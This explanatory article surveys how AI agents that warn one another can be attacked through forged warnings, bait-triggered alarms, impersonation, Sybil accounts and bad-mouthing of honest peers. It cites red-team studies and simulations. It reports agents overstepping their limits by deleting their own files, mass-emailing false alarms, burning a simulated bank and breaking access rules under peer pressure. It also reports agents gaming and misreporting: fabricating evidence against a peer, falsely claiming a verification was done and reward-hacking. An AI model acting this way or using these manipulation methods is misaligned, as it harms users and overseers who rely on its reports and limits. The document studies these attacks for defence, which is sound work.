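# False warnings and false alarms as attacks on AI agents that defend one another

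## What is a false warning attack on AI agents that defend one another?

A false warning attack is an attempt to harm a group of AI agents by convincing them of a danger that does not exist. Agents that work together can protect one another by sharing warnings. For example, an agent that finds a malicious web page can tell the others to avoid it. An attacker can exploit this by sending a false warning, which may lead agents to shun an honest agent, stop useful work or install a "fix" that the attacker wrote. Agents that have seen many false warnings may also ignore a true one. Researchers have studied techniques that these attacks use, such as impersonation and fake accounts, much more than forged warnings themselves, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

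### Agents, shared memory and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages, running code or editing files, over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Text files held its instructions, personality and long-term notes, and the agent could rewrite all of them. The software gave the model the instruction files at every turn, so a line that someone got into those files still steered the agent days later.

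Agents form a multi-agent system when the output of one can affect another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, lists the routes as messages, shared state, collective decisions and delegated actions. Messages and shared state matter most for warnings. A message goes to a particular recipient at a particular time, while shared state, such as a common memory or a project plan, can influence agents that read it long after the exchange that produced it. Some systems show every agent the full message history, and others pass on only part of it.

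A peer warning is a message in which one agent tells another that some content, request or party is dangerous. It travels over a warning channel, which can be a direct message, a shared forum, shared memory or alerts from a monitoring program.

Agents most need to warn each other about prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C gives a standard example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, and nothing in that process marks which parts are commands and which are data. Programmers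 could fix a similar weakness in database software by keeping commands and data separate, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists defence against prompt injection among the work developers still have to do.

The problem is worse in a group, because an injected prompt can include an instruction to pass it on. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed such prompts copying themselves from agent to agent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a related spread, in which agents write an idea into their own instruction files and pass it along. An early warning from the first agent to notice could stop the spread.

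### One message, true and forged

Suppose three agents share a code repository. A writer agent adds features, a reviewer agent checks them, and a release agent ships the result to customers. The writer has just started using version 4.2 of an outside library. While checking that change, the reviewer finds a passage in the library's documentation that tells AI agents to copy the repository's access keys to an outside address. It posts a warning to the shared channel that version 4.2 contains a prompt injection that steals keys, and that the writer has read it and may be compromised. It asks the other agents to hold the release and go back to version 4.1. The release agent does both, and sets aside the writer's changes until a human has looked at them. It never opens the documentation containing the injection, and the keys aren't copied.

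Now suppose an attacker gets the same words into the channel when version 4.2 is clean, the writer is working normally, and version 4.1 has a security hole the attacker knows how to exploit. The release agent does what it did before, but this time an honest agent loses its place in the team, customers wait for a release that had nothing wrong with it, and the project returns to the version with the hole.

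Most of the forged message is a claim about the world followed by reasonable advice, in the tone a careful colleague would use. It need not contain a prompt injection in the strict sense, so a filter that looks for hidden commands has little to detect.

### What the attacker wants

One aim is to make agents distrust an honest peer. The system usually quarantines a suspected agent, cutting it off from messages, tools or shared work. This makes sense when the agent has picked up a self-spreading prompt, which is why an attacker would want to trigger it against an agent that has not. The best target is probably the agent that would have caught the attacker's next move, which in the example is the reviewer.

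The attacker may also want to stop work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attackers' goals into the three classic ones of computer security, which are confidentiality (stealing data), integrity (altering what a system does) and availability (keeping it from working). A false alarm that freezes a release is an attack on availability, since the only damage is the delay. Yang and colleagues found little direct research on availability and far more on attacks that spread through a group or sway its decisions.

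A false warning that gets an agent to adopt the attacker's fix is an attack on integrity, and its effects can outlast the scare. Warnings tend to come with advice, such as downgrading a library, applying a patch, or adding a rule to a memory file. An agent that would refuse an unexplained request to change its own configuration has a reason to agree once an alarm has gone off.

Warning fatigue, in which earlier false warnings weaken the response to true ones, takes longer to develop. Suppose the repository's channel carries two warnings a month, both true, so its credibility (the share of its warnings that are true) is 100%. An attacker who adds 18 false warnings a month lowers that to 10%, and any agent or engineer who learns from experience will begin to skip the channel's warnings. Unlike distrust, stoppage and the planted fix, fatigue doesn't require agents to believe the false warnings.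 It comes from agents checking them and finding nothing, so good checking alone doesn't protect against it.

### What the attacker controls

Attackers also differ in how much of the system they control. The weakest has no account and can only plant content where agents will read it, for instance on a web page or in a bug report. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with no authority over an agent persuaded it to keep a link in its memory file to a "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a holiday on which the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and the agent sent a manipulative email to another agent. A table of banned members, with reasons, led it to remove people from the chat server. The researcher needed a conversation to get the link stored and a reminder to set off the holiday, but otherwise only edited the document.

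An attacker who can impersonate a trusted party has an advantage. In the same laboratory, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already spoken, the agent noticed that the user ID did not match and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its memory and configuration files when asked. Later, a researcher again posed as the owner, falsely warned the agent that a certain person was threatening the owner, and asked it to tell everyone. The agent emailed its whole contact list. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), messages between agents have the same weakness, because an attacker can alter the metadata fields that other software treats as proof of who sent a message.

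Impersonation does not always work. Another researcher emailed two of the agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Neither agent believed the email, but their check was poor because they asked the same account that the email said had been taken over.

An attacker can also get around corroboration, the rule that an agent should wait for several reports of the same threat before acting, by using Sybil identities, which are several accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a human, used a forum and direct messages. The testers registered three agents with official-sounding names through the standard sign-up. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and named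 the other two as contacts who could confirm it. Many agents complied because every attempt to verify led them back to the attacker, but some recognized the deception and refused to treat agreement as proof. The reliability of corroboration therefore depends on who can join the network. Yang and colleagues argue that any guarantee of the form "safe as long as fewer than a third of members are malicious" means little until the system has admission rules that determine who counts as a member.

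The strongest of these attackers controls a real peer. Its warnings pass a check of the sender's identity because they come from the peer's own account, which also has a genuine history and reputation. On the same platform, Microsoft Research manipulated one established agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously. The attacker posted nothing itself, and nothing in the activity record led back to it.

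This order ranks attackers by what they control, not by how much effort it takes to gain that control. A successful prompt injection can move an outsider from the bottom of the list to the top, because the planted text gives the attacker control of a real peer in the group. Yang and colleagues also include attackers who control the infrastructure, such as the message router or the monitoring system. They could suppress true warnings as well as forge false ones.

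### Forged warnings, provoked alarms and honest mistakes

False warnings have different causes, and a defence against one kind may not work against another. A forged warning is an invented claim that an attacker wrote, or induced another agent to write, when no detector had found anything.

In a provoked alarm, the attacker uses harmless bait to set off a genuine detector, and a genuine agent passes on the alert. For example, a reviewer agent might run a filter that reacts to the phrase "ignore previous instructions". An attacker puts the phrase in a bug report, where it does nothing except trigger the filter, and the reviewer warns its peers in good faith. Digital signatures and identity checks don't help, because the warning really did come from the reviewer. David C advises against relying on such filters for a different reason, that attackers can always reword. A phrase filter can therefore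 miss a real attack and still react to bait.

A false warning can be an honest mistake with no attacker behind it, as when an agent misreads a log or a human colleague blames the wrong change for a failure. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that share defences somewhat as bodies build immunity. It suggests measuring an "autoimmunity rate", the rate at which a defence intervenes when nothing is wrong. That would be useful to know, but an operator who saw the rate rise could not tell from it alone whether the cause was mistakes or sabotage.

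The receiving agent usually cannot tell either. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested how 14 models respond when an agent's finished, correct work is falsely blamed for a later problem. The accusation could come from an attacker, a mistaken collaborator or a history that the agent itself had made up, and the agent had no way to tell which. The worst model damaged its own correct work in 60% of runs. These accusations concerned past work rather than an attack, so the figure does not apply directly to false warnings, but it suggests that a false report can do serious harm whether or not it is malicious.

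### Why the defence creates the opening

A peer warning is valuable because it lets the receiver avoid a danger without being exposed to it. The release agent could test the reviewer's claim by reading the documentation for version 4.2, but if the claim is true, reading it would infect the agent. The warning can therefore protect the release agent only if the agent changes its behaviour on the reviewer's word.

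There is evidence that warnings have this effect. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an honest warning cut the number of agents that cheated on a task from 54 of 84 to 18. The warning named the faulty test and the rule at stake, so perhaps the agents could see for themselves that it was right. A forged warning might have had less effect.

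Agents can also comply more readily with their peers than with other sources. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a malicious action when a peer agent requested it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives the study's figure as 82.4%, presumably from another version, compared with 41.2% for direct prompt injection. Running a program on request is different from heeding a warning, but in both cases the agent assumes that its peer means well.

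Agents can guard against false warnings by trusting their peers less, and Microsoft Research recommends that models treat messages from other agents as untrusted input. Taken to the limit, however, this would also remove the protection that true warnings provide. The release agent would give the reviewer's true warning no more weight than a stranger's comment, and would ship the release. As long as it cannot tell a true warning from a forged one, it has to respond to both in the same way, so any change that makes it act faster on the reviewer's warnings also makes it act faster on the attacker's. Yang and colleagues see signs that the defensive parts of a multi-agent system can become part of its attack surface, though they found little systematic evidence on how those parts fail.

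## Do AI agents warn one another, and do the warnings help?

AI agents warn one another, often without anyone telling them to. Researchers have seen this in a laboratory, on a company's internal platform, on a public social network and in simulated towns. It is less clear that the warnings prevent much harm, because none of these studies compared agents that received warnings with similar agents that did not. In the simulated towns, some agents recognized an attack, warned their neighbours and then did what the attacker wanted.

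### Doug warns Mira

The most detailed record of a peer warning comes from the laboratory of Shapira and colleagues. Their six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, memory files and a command line. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server with their owner, Andy. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines. A timer was supposed to prompt each agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but it often failed, and humans started most of their activity.

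A researcher named Natalie wrote to Doug and Mira separately and asked each to move a file. Doug refused, and Mira complied. Andy then reminded both agents to check their email and handle the replies, which led each to post a summary of its recent activity in their joint channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that Natalie had tried the same pattern on both of them, starting with a legitimate research conversation, then asking for directory listings, then asking them to move files and show the result. Doug called this social engineering (manipulating whoever operates a system rather than breaking the software) and thought she was probing their file systems. Mira explained that it had trusted the research context, asked Andy whether it should be more like Doug, and told Doug it would stop complying with file requests from Natalie.

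The warning arrived after Mira had moved the file, so it could only help with the next request. Shapira and colleagues do not report one. An agent's promise was also weak evidence of what it would do. Another of their agents, Ash, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it.

It isn't clear that the warning was true, either. Natalie was one of twenty people the study had encouraged to try to break the agents, so Doug may have caught a real attempt. But Shapira and colleagues describe the exchanges behind this case as routine and report no harm from the moved file, so Doug may have misjudged an ordinary request.

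Mira had some grounds for believing Doug. The requests in Doug's list matched ones that Mira had received, the sequence resembled a known trick, and the message came from a familiar peer. A false warning could have all of these features. Someone who wanted to cut Natalie off could list innocent requests she had really made and label them "social engineering". Mira could confirm the requests from its own records, but it couldn't confirm the label, which is what changed its policy. This is an inference from a single exchange, since nobody sent Mira a forged warning.

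The same two agents were much more skeptical of a warning from outside, and rejected the email about an impostor in their owner's accounts. Each treated the other's agreement as further support, although both were relying on the same Discord account. The sender, posing as Andy, offered other proof of identity, such as a photograph, and Doug answered that accepting methods the sender controlled would let the sender define what counts as proof. The reasoning is sound, but Shapira and colleagues point out that it would also have shut out an owner who had lost the accounts. In these two cases, the agents seem to have gone more by who was speaking than by anything they had checked.

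### From warnings to a shared norm

Microsoft Research watched warnings spread through a much larger group of agents on its internal platform. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post, send messages, schedule meetings for their users, pay one another and trade in a marketplace. When the testers arrived, the agents had already been talking for weeks and had earned reputations through one another's votes.

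In one of the tests, the testers sent a single agent a message disguised as a relay game. It told the agent to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group gave up their users' data and passed the message on. It circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 calls to the models, stopping only when the agents reached limits on how much they could do. If the second agent had warned the remaining four instead of forwarding the message, and they had believed the warning, they might have kept their users' data private.

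Elsewhere on the platform, a few agents started raising alarms. One gradually began posting that it was seeing more and more suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a generic line about protecting its user's private data. The testers' attacks also set off a discussion that prompted another agent to write a privacy manifesto, which became a top post. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language while refusing attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft Research, new agents adopted the better norms before encountering the attacks.

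This is the best evidence from a live system that agents can make one another safer by talking, but it is limited. Microsoft Research doesn't report how many refusals there were before and after the manifesto, and it had no comparison group of agents that never saw the manifesto. Agents that had already met an attack might have refused it the second time without the manifesto, and their borrowed wording shows only that they had read the post. The newcomers are a better test because they had no such experience, but Microsoft Research gives no figures for them.

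The manifesto also differs from Doug's warning, which made a claim about a particular person that could be false. A rule such as "don't give your user's private data to other agents" contains no accusation, and an agent can judge whether it is sensible without knowing who wrote it or what happened yesterday. An attacker would gain little by forging a sensible rule. General rules can therefore provide some of the protection of warnings with less exposure to false ones. They can't replace warnings altogether, because a release agent can't learn from a general rule that version 4.2 of a library became dangerous this morning. Agents depend for such specific claims on channels that also carry false ones, and on this same platform a fabricated accusation against an honest agent drew in dozens of others.

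### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network that admits only AI agents. It had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Many agents post instructions for others to follow. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examines how often other agents object, using an archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents.

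Manik and Wang sorted posts and comments by keyword. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained any term from a list that included "run", "use", "should" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. A comment counted as an endorsement if it contained phrases like "good idea", and as norm enforcement (in effect, a caution) if it contained phrases like "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Cautions made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts, and endorsements a slightly smaller share. They plot the difference but don't state its size in the text. Across all posts, most comments fell into neither group, and endorsements outnumbered cautions.

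Manik and Wang take this as a sign that agents regulate one another selectively, but the keywords make that hard to judge. "Use" appears in many harmless sentences, and a comment reading "this isn't risky" could count as a caution. A post giving security advice might well contain commands and attract comments with the word "unsafe" from agents that agree with it.

The archive has only about one comment for every seven posts, so at least 85% of the posts have no comment in it. It consists of periodic snapshots and may have missed some comments. Still, most dangerous posts probably went unchallenged, unless they attracted far more comments than the rest. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction, so they could not tell whether a caution stopped an agent from doing so.

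*Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, a report by the security vendor Zenity Labs on attacks on Moltbook, describes an account that drew agents in with an emotional story. The account claimed that its human abused it and that it was publishing the human's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Its other threads contained prompt injections telling readers to build themselves a tool that transfers cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents analysed the attack in the comments, told others not to process the post, and noted that it could spread like a worm. Zenity Labs gives no count of these warnings and did not verify whether the attack ever succeeded.

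Even a correct warning may come too late if it is posted as a comment under the malicious post, because an agent that reads the thread from the top takes in the injected prompt first. To prevent that exposure, the warning has to reach agents another way. Zenity Labs mentions a community threat feed, in which agents help find threats through an add-on and humans review the findings.

Zenity Labs notes that an exposed database had let anyone take control of agents on the site, so humans may have written some of the posts and comments that look like agents defending one another.

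### Attacks on eight simulated towns

Emergence AI, a New York startup that develops AI agents, staged attacks on whole communities of agents. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulation platform on which the company can subject agents to phishing, prompt injection and privacy breaches, and then observe whether the damage spreads and how the population recovers. The company released the results of a second study, Emergence World 2, on 15 September 2026.

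The fullest account is *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Qubit. Eight simulated towns began in the same state, each with ten agents, a town hall, a bank, a library and a police station. Seven towns each ran on a single model, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed several. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real daily news. They needed credits to buy energy, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that spent 24 hours at zero energy. Most towns lasted 16 days. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the Grok 4.3 town died out on the fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy, so only seven towns faced the attacks.

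The first attack was a phishing campaign that began on the fourth day. An anonymous message linked to a page that promised free credits and supplied code to run. A second message made a similar offer in a resident's name. The third contained the malicious instructions itself, so agents no longer had to open a link. Inc. Russia reports that agents in all seven towns recognized the threat and warned others.

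In the Gemini town, a warning achieved little. One agent correctly identified the attack within minutes, and the community received a warning, but all ten agents still came into contact with the attack. One used the code to raise its own bank balance, and three days later burned down the bank, believing this would create new money. The town's money flowed to accounts the attacker had specified, and internal data went to an outside server. The agent that had first identified the attack later copied the attacker's style to cheat its peers out of money.

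The attack's effects also outlasted the warnings. In the town that ran on Mistral Medium 3.5, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent found the link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign had ended and tried to open it, but by then the page was offline. Qubit reports that no town removed what the attack had left behind. A warning not to open a link does not remove copies already saved in memory, and an agent that reads its notes a week later may find the link without the warning.

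According to Emergence AI, recognizing the danger and acting on it were separate processes, so a model could correctly identify an attack and still run the code. Incentives may also have contributed. The agents needed credits to survive and the page offered free ones, so a warned agent still had a reason to try it. A warning that accurately described a working exploit could even have encouraged other agents to use it.

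On the tenth day the researchers sent what was in effect a forged warning, a circular in the name of the town hall claiming that human lawmakers were organizing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town and its residents. No town checked the claim before reacting. The Gemini town passed its first constitutional amendment 78 minutes later, followed by five more, and ordered its bank dissolved. In the DeepSeek town, agents established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, and published a correction. Over the next five days, agents there still cited the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the correction. The Claude town took two days to refute the claim in public, according to Inc. Russia.

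So some agents still did what their peers had correctly warned them against, while whole towns responded to a false warning from an apparent authority. The comparison isn't fair, because the circular carried the town hall's name and threatened the agents' existence. Heeding the phishing warning also meant giving up free money, whereas responding to the circular mostly meant holding meetings and votes. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that agents that do too little about true warnings will at least be slow to act on false ones.

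*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a scenario in which agents accepted other agents' false claims without verifying them and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley does not say whether the false claims caused the vote.

The last attack was a small test of public norms like the one in Microsoft's manifesto. On the thirteenth day the researchers gave every town a search tool that could read other agents' private diaries, and said openly that it came from a hack. In the GPT town, one agent posted within six minutes that it would not search others' diaries for blackmail material. No agent there read another's notes, though they may have behaved just as well without the pledge. In the Qwen 3.7 Max town, an agent made a similar pledge and then searched its neighbours' files six times.

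Each model had only one town to itself, so a difference between two towns could be due to the models or to chance. According to Techno-Science, the researchers built the environment to expose weaknesses, and real workplaces may be less dangerous. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells services based on the idea that the surrounding system should protect agents from their own bad judgement. However, Qubit notes that the data are public.

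### What agents would lose by ignoring warnings

The reward-hacking experiment is still the clearest measurement of a benefit. An honest warning sharply reduced cheating, but the experiment involved no outside attacker. There is no equivalent figure for attacks, although it would not be hard to get one. Researchers could run the same attack on two copies of a group, allow warnings between agents in only one, and count how many agents were captured in each. Emergence AI could have run this test, since it can start several towns from the same state, but it used the towns to compare models.

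Without that experiment, we can only estimate how much agents lose by ignoring peer warnings. In the Gemini town they might have lost almost nothing, because they were already acting as if the warning did not matter. The loss was probably larger on Microsoft's platform, if the newcomers refused attacks because of what older agents had written. The relay game suggests that the potential loss is larger still, because when an attack takes minutes to pass through a group, an early alarm could protect most of its members.

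Getting that benefit would require warnings to lead to action. Emergence AI would rather not depend on warnings, and recommends systems in which an agent cannot run outside code or pay an unknown address, whatever it believes. Fixed limits can only cover dangers that the designers foresaw. For other dangers, a system could enforce peer warnings automatically, blocking a link or isolating an agent as soon as a peer reports it. The Gemini town would probably have kept more of its money that way. But anyone able to forge a warning could then block a harmless link or isolate an honest agent without persuading any agent to cooperate.

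## How can a false warning turn agents against a legitimate peer?

A false warning can turn agents against a legitimate peer when it comes from an agent they trust and a few others appear to agree. In the best-documented case, an attacker arranged little more than that, and dozens of agents joined in. Some made up evidence, and an agent that objected got more downvotes than upvotes. The attack resembles bad-mouthing, which researchers on reputation systems have studied since at least 2014, except that a bad-mouther normally has to supply the false ratings, while AI agents can persuade one another to supply them.

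### The accusation against Charlie

In tests on Microsoft Research's internal platform, the testers tried to damage one agent's reputation across the whole network without revealing their own part in it. Microsoft Research calls the attacker Alice, the accuser Bob and the target Charlie. Alice manipulated Bob into posting a false claim on the public forum that Charlie was behaving suspiciously. Alice then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments.

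The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, on a platform with just over a hundred. Bob wrote 108 of them, and the other agents averaged between four and five each. Some agents added false details, including a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent's comment calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. Bob's human owner had neither written the accusation nor approved it.

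Microsoft Research does not report what happened to Charlie afterwards, including its reputation score and how many agents, if any, stopped working with it. The platform based each agent's score on other agents' votes and comments, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. Charlie could therefore have lost tools because of the thread without anyone deciding to quarantine it. The agents that commented may not have believed the accusation, since an agent may reply to a busy thread just because it is there. The case is good evidence that a false accusation can gather public support, but weaker evidence that the support shuts an honest agent out.

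### What Alice did and what the agents added

Alice needed an accuser. Bob had weeks of history on the platform, so other agents had more reason to listen to Bob than to a new account. Using Bob also protected Alice, because Bob would have taken the blame if the claim had been shown to be false. It is unclear how much Bob's standing mattered, since the testers did not have an unknown agent post the same claim for comparison.

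Bob then kept the discussion going. Microsoft Research doesn't say whether Alice prompted any of the 108 comments, but Alice may not have needed to. Whenever the platform's timer activated Bob, new replies to its post would have given it an obvious next thing to do. The platform imposed a 30-minute delay between posts. If the delay also applied to comments, Bob would have needed more than two days to write 108 of them.

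Alice also gave the post early upvotes and comments, which made it more visible. As engagement grew, more agents treated the claim as credible and spread it further, and the attacker probably contributed less from then on. Votes on a forum affect what agents see, and they also look like a judgement on whether it is true. An agent that came late to Bob's post could see that many others had approved of the accusation, but not that few or none of them had checked it.

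The source of the invented evidence is harder to identify. Some of it came from the agents Alice had nudged, but Microsoft Research does not separate their comments from those of agents that joined on their own. It's plausible that agents invented details without prompting. In another test on the platform, an agent reported that it had completed a verification process, but the system logs contained no sign of it. A language model writes what fits the text so far, and another description of odd behaviour by Charlie fits well in a thread where several agents have already given one.

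These details made the accusation more convincing. "Behaving suspiciously" is too vague to confirm or refute, but "probing for access permissions" sounds like something an agent found in a log. The more specific claim also came from an agent other than Bob, so a reader might take it for a second, independent observation. A rule that required three reports before acting would not have helped, because the thread contained many times that number, all traceable to one false claim.

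An accusation of probing would be especially believable against the reviewer agent from the code repository, because its job is to open other agents' files, ask for access and look for exposed keys. As with Doug's list of Natalie's requests, every detail could be accurate even though calling the behavior probing would be false.

As far as Microsoft Research reports, the agents silenced the objector without help from Alice. The scoring system may have encouraged this. An agent risks losing access to tools if its objection is downvoted, and gains standing if its accusation is upvoted. Agents that learned from such a forum would learn to join accusations, or at least to keep quiet about them. Agents that do object can also fail because they lack the tools to act. Import AI (2026) describes a group of 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat,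 the cheating spread, and others tried to stop it but couldn't.

Alice therefore had to supply a false claim, a respectable agent to make it and a few early supporters. The other agents produced most of the volume, probably supplied some of the evidence, and pressured the dissenter. These findings come from one campaign against one target, and the testers did not report a version without the early supporters, so it is unclear whether Bob's post would have spread without them.

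### An emergency message to every contact

Shapira and colleagues tried a simpler attack that targeted a human. They had watched Doug warn Mira about Natalie, and thought this habit of sharing suspicions was both encouraging and risky. After the two-week study ended, Natalie tried to exploit the habit. Posing as Chris, the owner of the agent Ash, she reported an emergency in which a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. She told Ash to email all its contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook.

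Ash replied that it was acting immediately, and sent the emails. Within minutes, several research participants contacted Natalie to ask about the message. Ash could not post on Moltbook, but only because the site had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

The target was almost certainly fictitious, since "Haman Harasha" is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. Ash had no past dealings with the man that could contradict the story, which made this attack easier than the one on Charlie. But the name should have made it harder, because it was a strong hint to a model trained on the Bible that the story might be false.

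Natalie needed no early supporters, because the apparent authority of an owner was enough to turn one private message into a mass mailing. But it is unclear whether anyone believed the mailing. Shapira and colleagues say that the man's reputation suffered among the agents and the public, yet the reactions they describe came from people who asked what was going on or complained about spam, without adding accusations. How other agents would have reacted to Ash's message is unknown.

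An earlier attempt to spread a false alarm through the same laboratory had failed. A researcher named Sam asked an agent to publish an urgent "Protocol Sync" notice on a simulated version of Moltbook. The notice contained coded instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false story that a server was about to wipe its data. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when Sam put similar instructions in an image.

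Sam's notice contained hidden commands and Sam did not appear to be the agent's owner, while Natalie wrote in plain language and did appear to be the owner. The two tests may have used different agents, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that agents are better at spotting the technical signs of an attack than at doubting an ordinary accusation.

False alarms can spread from agents to people. On Microsoft's platform, agents forwarded made-up security alerts to the humans they worked for, so the alerts reached people the attacker had never contacted. Those people might well trust an alert from their own agent, and some of them could revoke another agent's access.

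### Bad-mouthing in reputation systems

Online markets, file-sharing networks and sensor networks had this problem long before language models. Their members often deal with strangers, so many of these systems turn ratings into a reputation score. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes bad-mouthing, or slandering, as spreading false information about a member's behaviour or the quality of its data to lower its reputation. Ballot stuffing does the opposite, raising a score with false praise. In *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021), a bad-mouther gives negative feedback regardless of what the target does, so the target can't protect itself by behaving well.

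A few false ratings can be enough to take away a legitimate agent's authority. Suppose an agent's score is the share of its ratings that are positive, and an agent below 70% loses the right to block a release. The reviewer agent has 18 positive ratings out of 20, so its score is 90%. One false negative rating lowers the score to 86%, and the reviewer can still block a release. Six lower it to 18 out of 26, or 69%, and the reviewer loses that right, though its work is as good as before.

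In general, if an agent has *P* positive ratings out of *N* and the threshold is *t*, the attacker needs more than *P*/*t* − *N* false ratings to push its score below the threshold. For the reviewer, that is 18/0.7 − 20, or about 5.7, so the attacker needs six. An agent with the same 90% score from 200 ratings would fall below the threshold only at the 58th false rating, while a newcomer with two ratings, both positive, would fall below it at the first. This rule therefore gives real protection to agents with long records but almost none to new agents.

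*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) makes a similar distinction between lone attackers and groups. It covers networks whose members pass pieces of video to one another, where some members send corrupted pieces. Each member judges the others partly by its own experience and partly by recommendations. The paper treats the effect of a single bad-mouther, a member that gives others false bad reviews, as negligible, but a colluding group can shift the recommendations. The paper also concludes that bad-mouthing is unavoidable as long as recommendations count for anything. Agents face the same problem with peer warnings.

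In this older form of the attack, the number of false ratings depends on how many accounts the attacker controls or how many accomplices it can find. Defenders can therefore make new accounts harder to create, which the 2025 survey recommends as a defense against fake identities. That would have done little against Alice, who didn't need fake accounts for the campaign against Charlie. If six established agents read Bob's post and give Charlie a negative rating, all six ratings come from genuine members, and most of them may think they are protecting the network.

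A negative rating only takes one point from one score, whereas a warning makes a claim that other agents can repeat, embellish and save in memory. A warning might also work against an agent with a long record. An agent with 200 ratings is safe from a handful of false ones, but a claim that an attacker took it over this morning gives others a reason to disregard all 200.

Clearing an honest agent's name can be difficult too. Attackers with bad scores sometimes rejoin under a new identity, a trick known as whitewashing, which can help because, according to the survey, some systems rank a member with no score above one with a negative score. A slandered agent could do the same. Tying each account to a real-world identity stops attackers from doing this, but it also keeps false ratings attached to the slandered agent.

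### Direct persuasion and teammates who change course

The score example assumes that honest agents can be persuaded to join. The most relevant experiment on what persuades them tested whether an agent would break a rule, not whether it would believe a warning. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes how the security company Check Point placed one agent in a simulated finance team. The agent's instructions barred it from a folder, but the report it had to write required a file from that folder. To obey, it had to say that it was stuck and ask for help.

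Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point wrote all the updates in advance, so it could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. It tuned the task so that the agent broke the rule roughly half the time without special pressure, but the actual baseline rate differed between series of runs, so each result needs to be compared with the baseline for its own series.

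| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent broke the rule | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate changed course | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates changed course | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates changed course | 98% | 44% |

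Direct persuasion backfired. When a teammate told the agent that it was choosing the worse option, the agent answered that the rule was categorical. The teammates who changed course instead said at first that they would obey the rule, and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like a sign of new information, whereas arguing for a violation from the start is easier to recognize as pressure.

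The experiment only partly supports the idea that apparent behaviour persuades agents more than bare claims do. The agent never saw anyone open a file, but read teammates' claims that they had. Such claims don't always persuade, since rule-breaking fell when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and said that several of them had already read the file. The reversals seem to have worked because the teammates had first taken the agent's side, or because they didn't pressure it.

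Direct claims may also work better in a false warning than they did in Check Point's experiment. There, teammates urged the agent to do something its instructions forbade, which may have put it on guard. A false warning urges caution, so an agent that grows suspicious when a peer tells it to open a forbidden folder may not react that way when a peer tells it to stay away from Charlie. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, which dates Check Point's publication to 12 October 2026, cautions that the experiment covered only one model in one controlled scenario.

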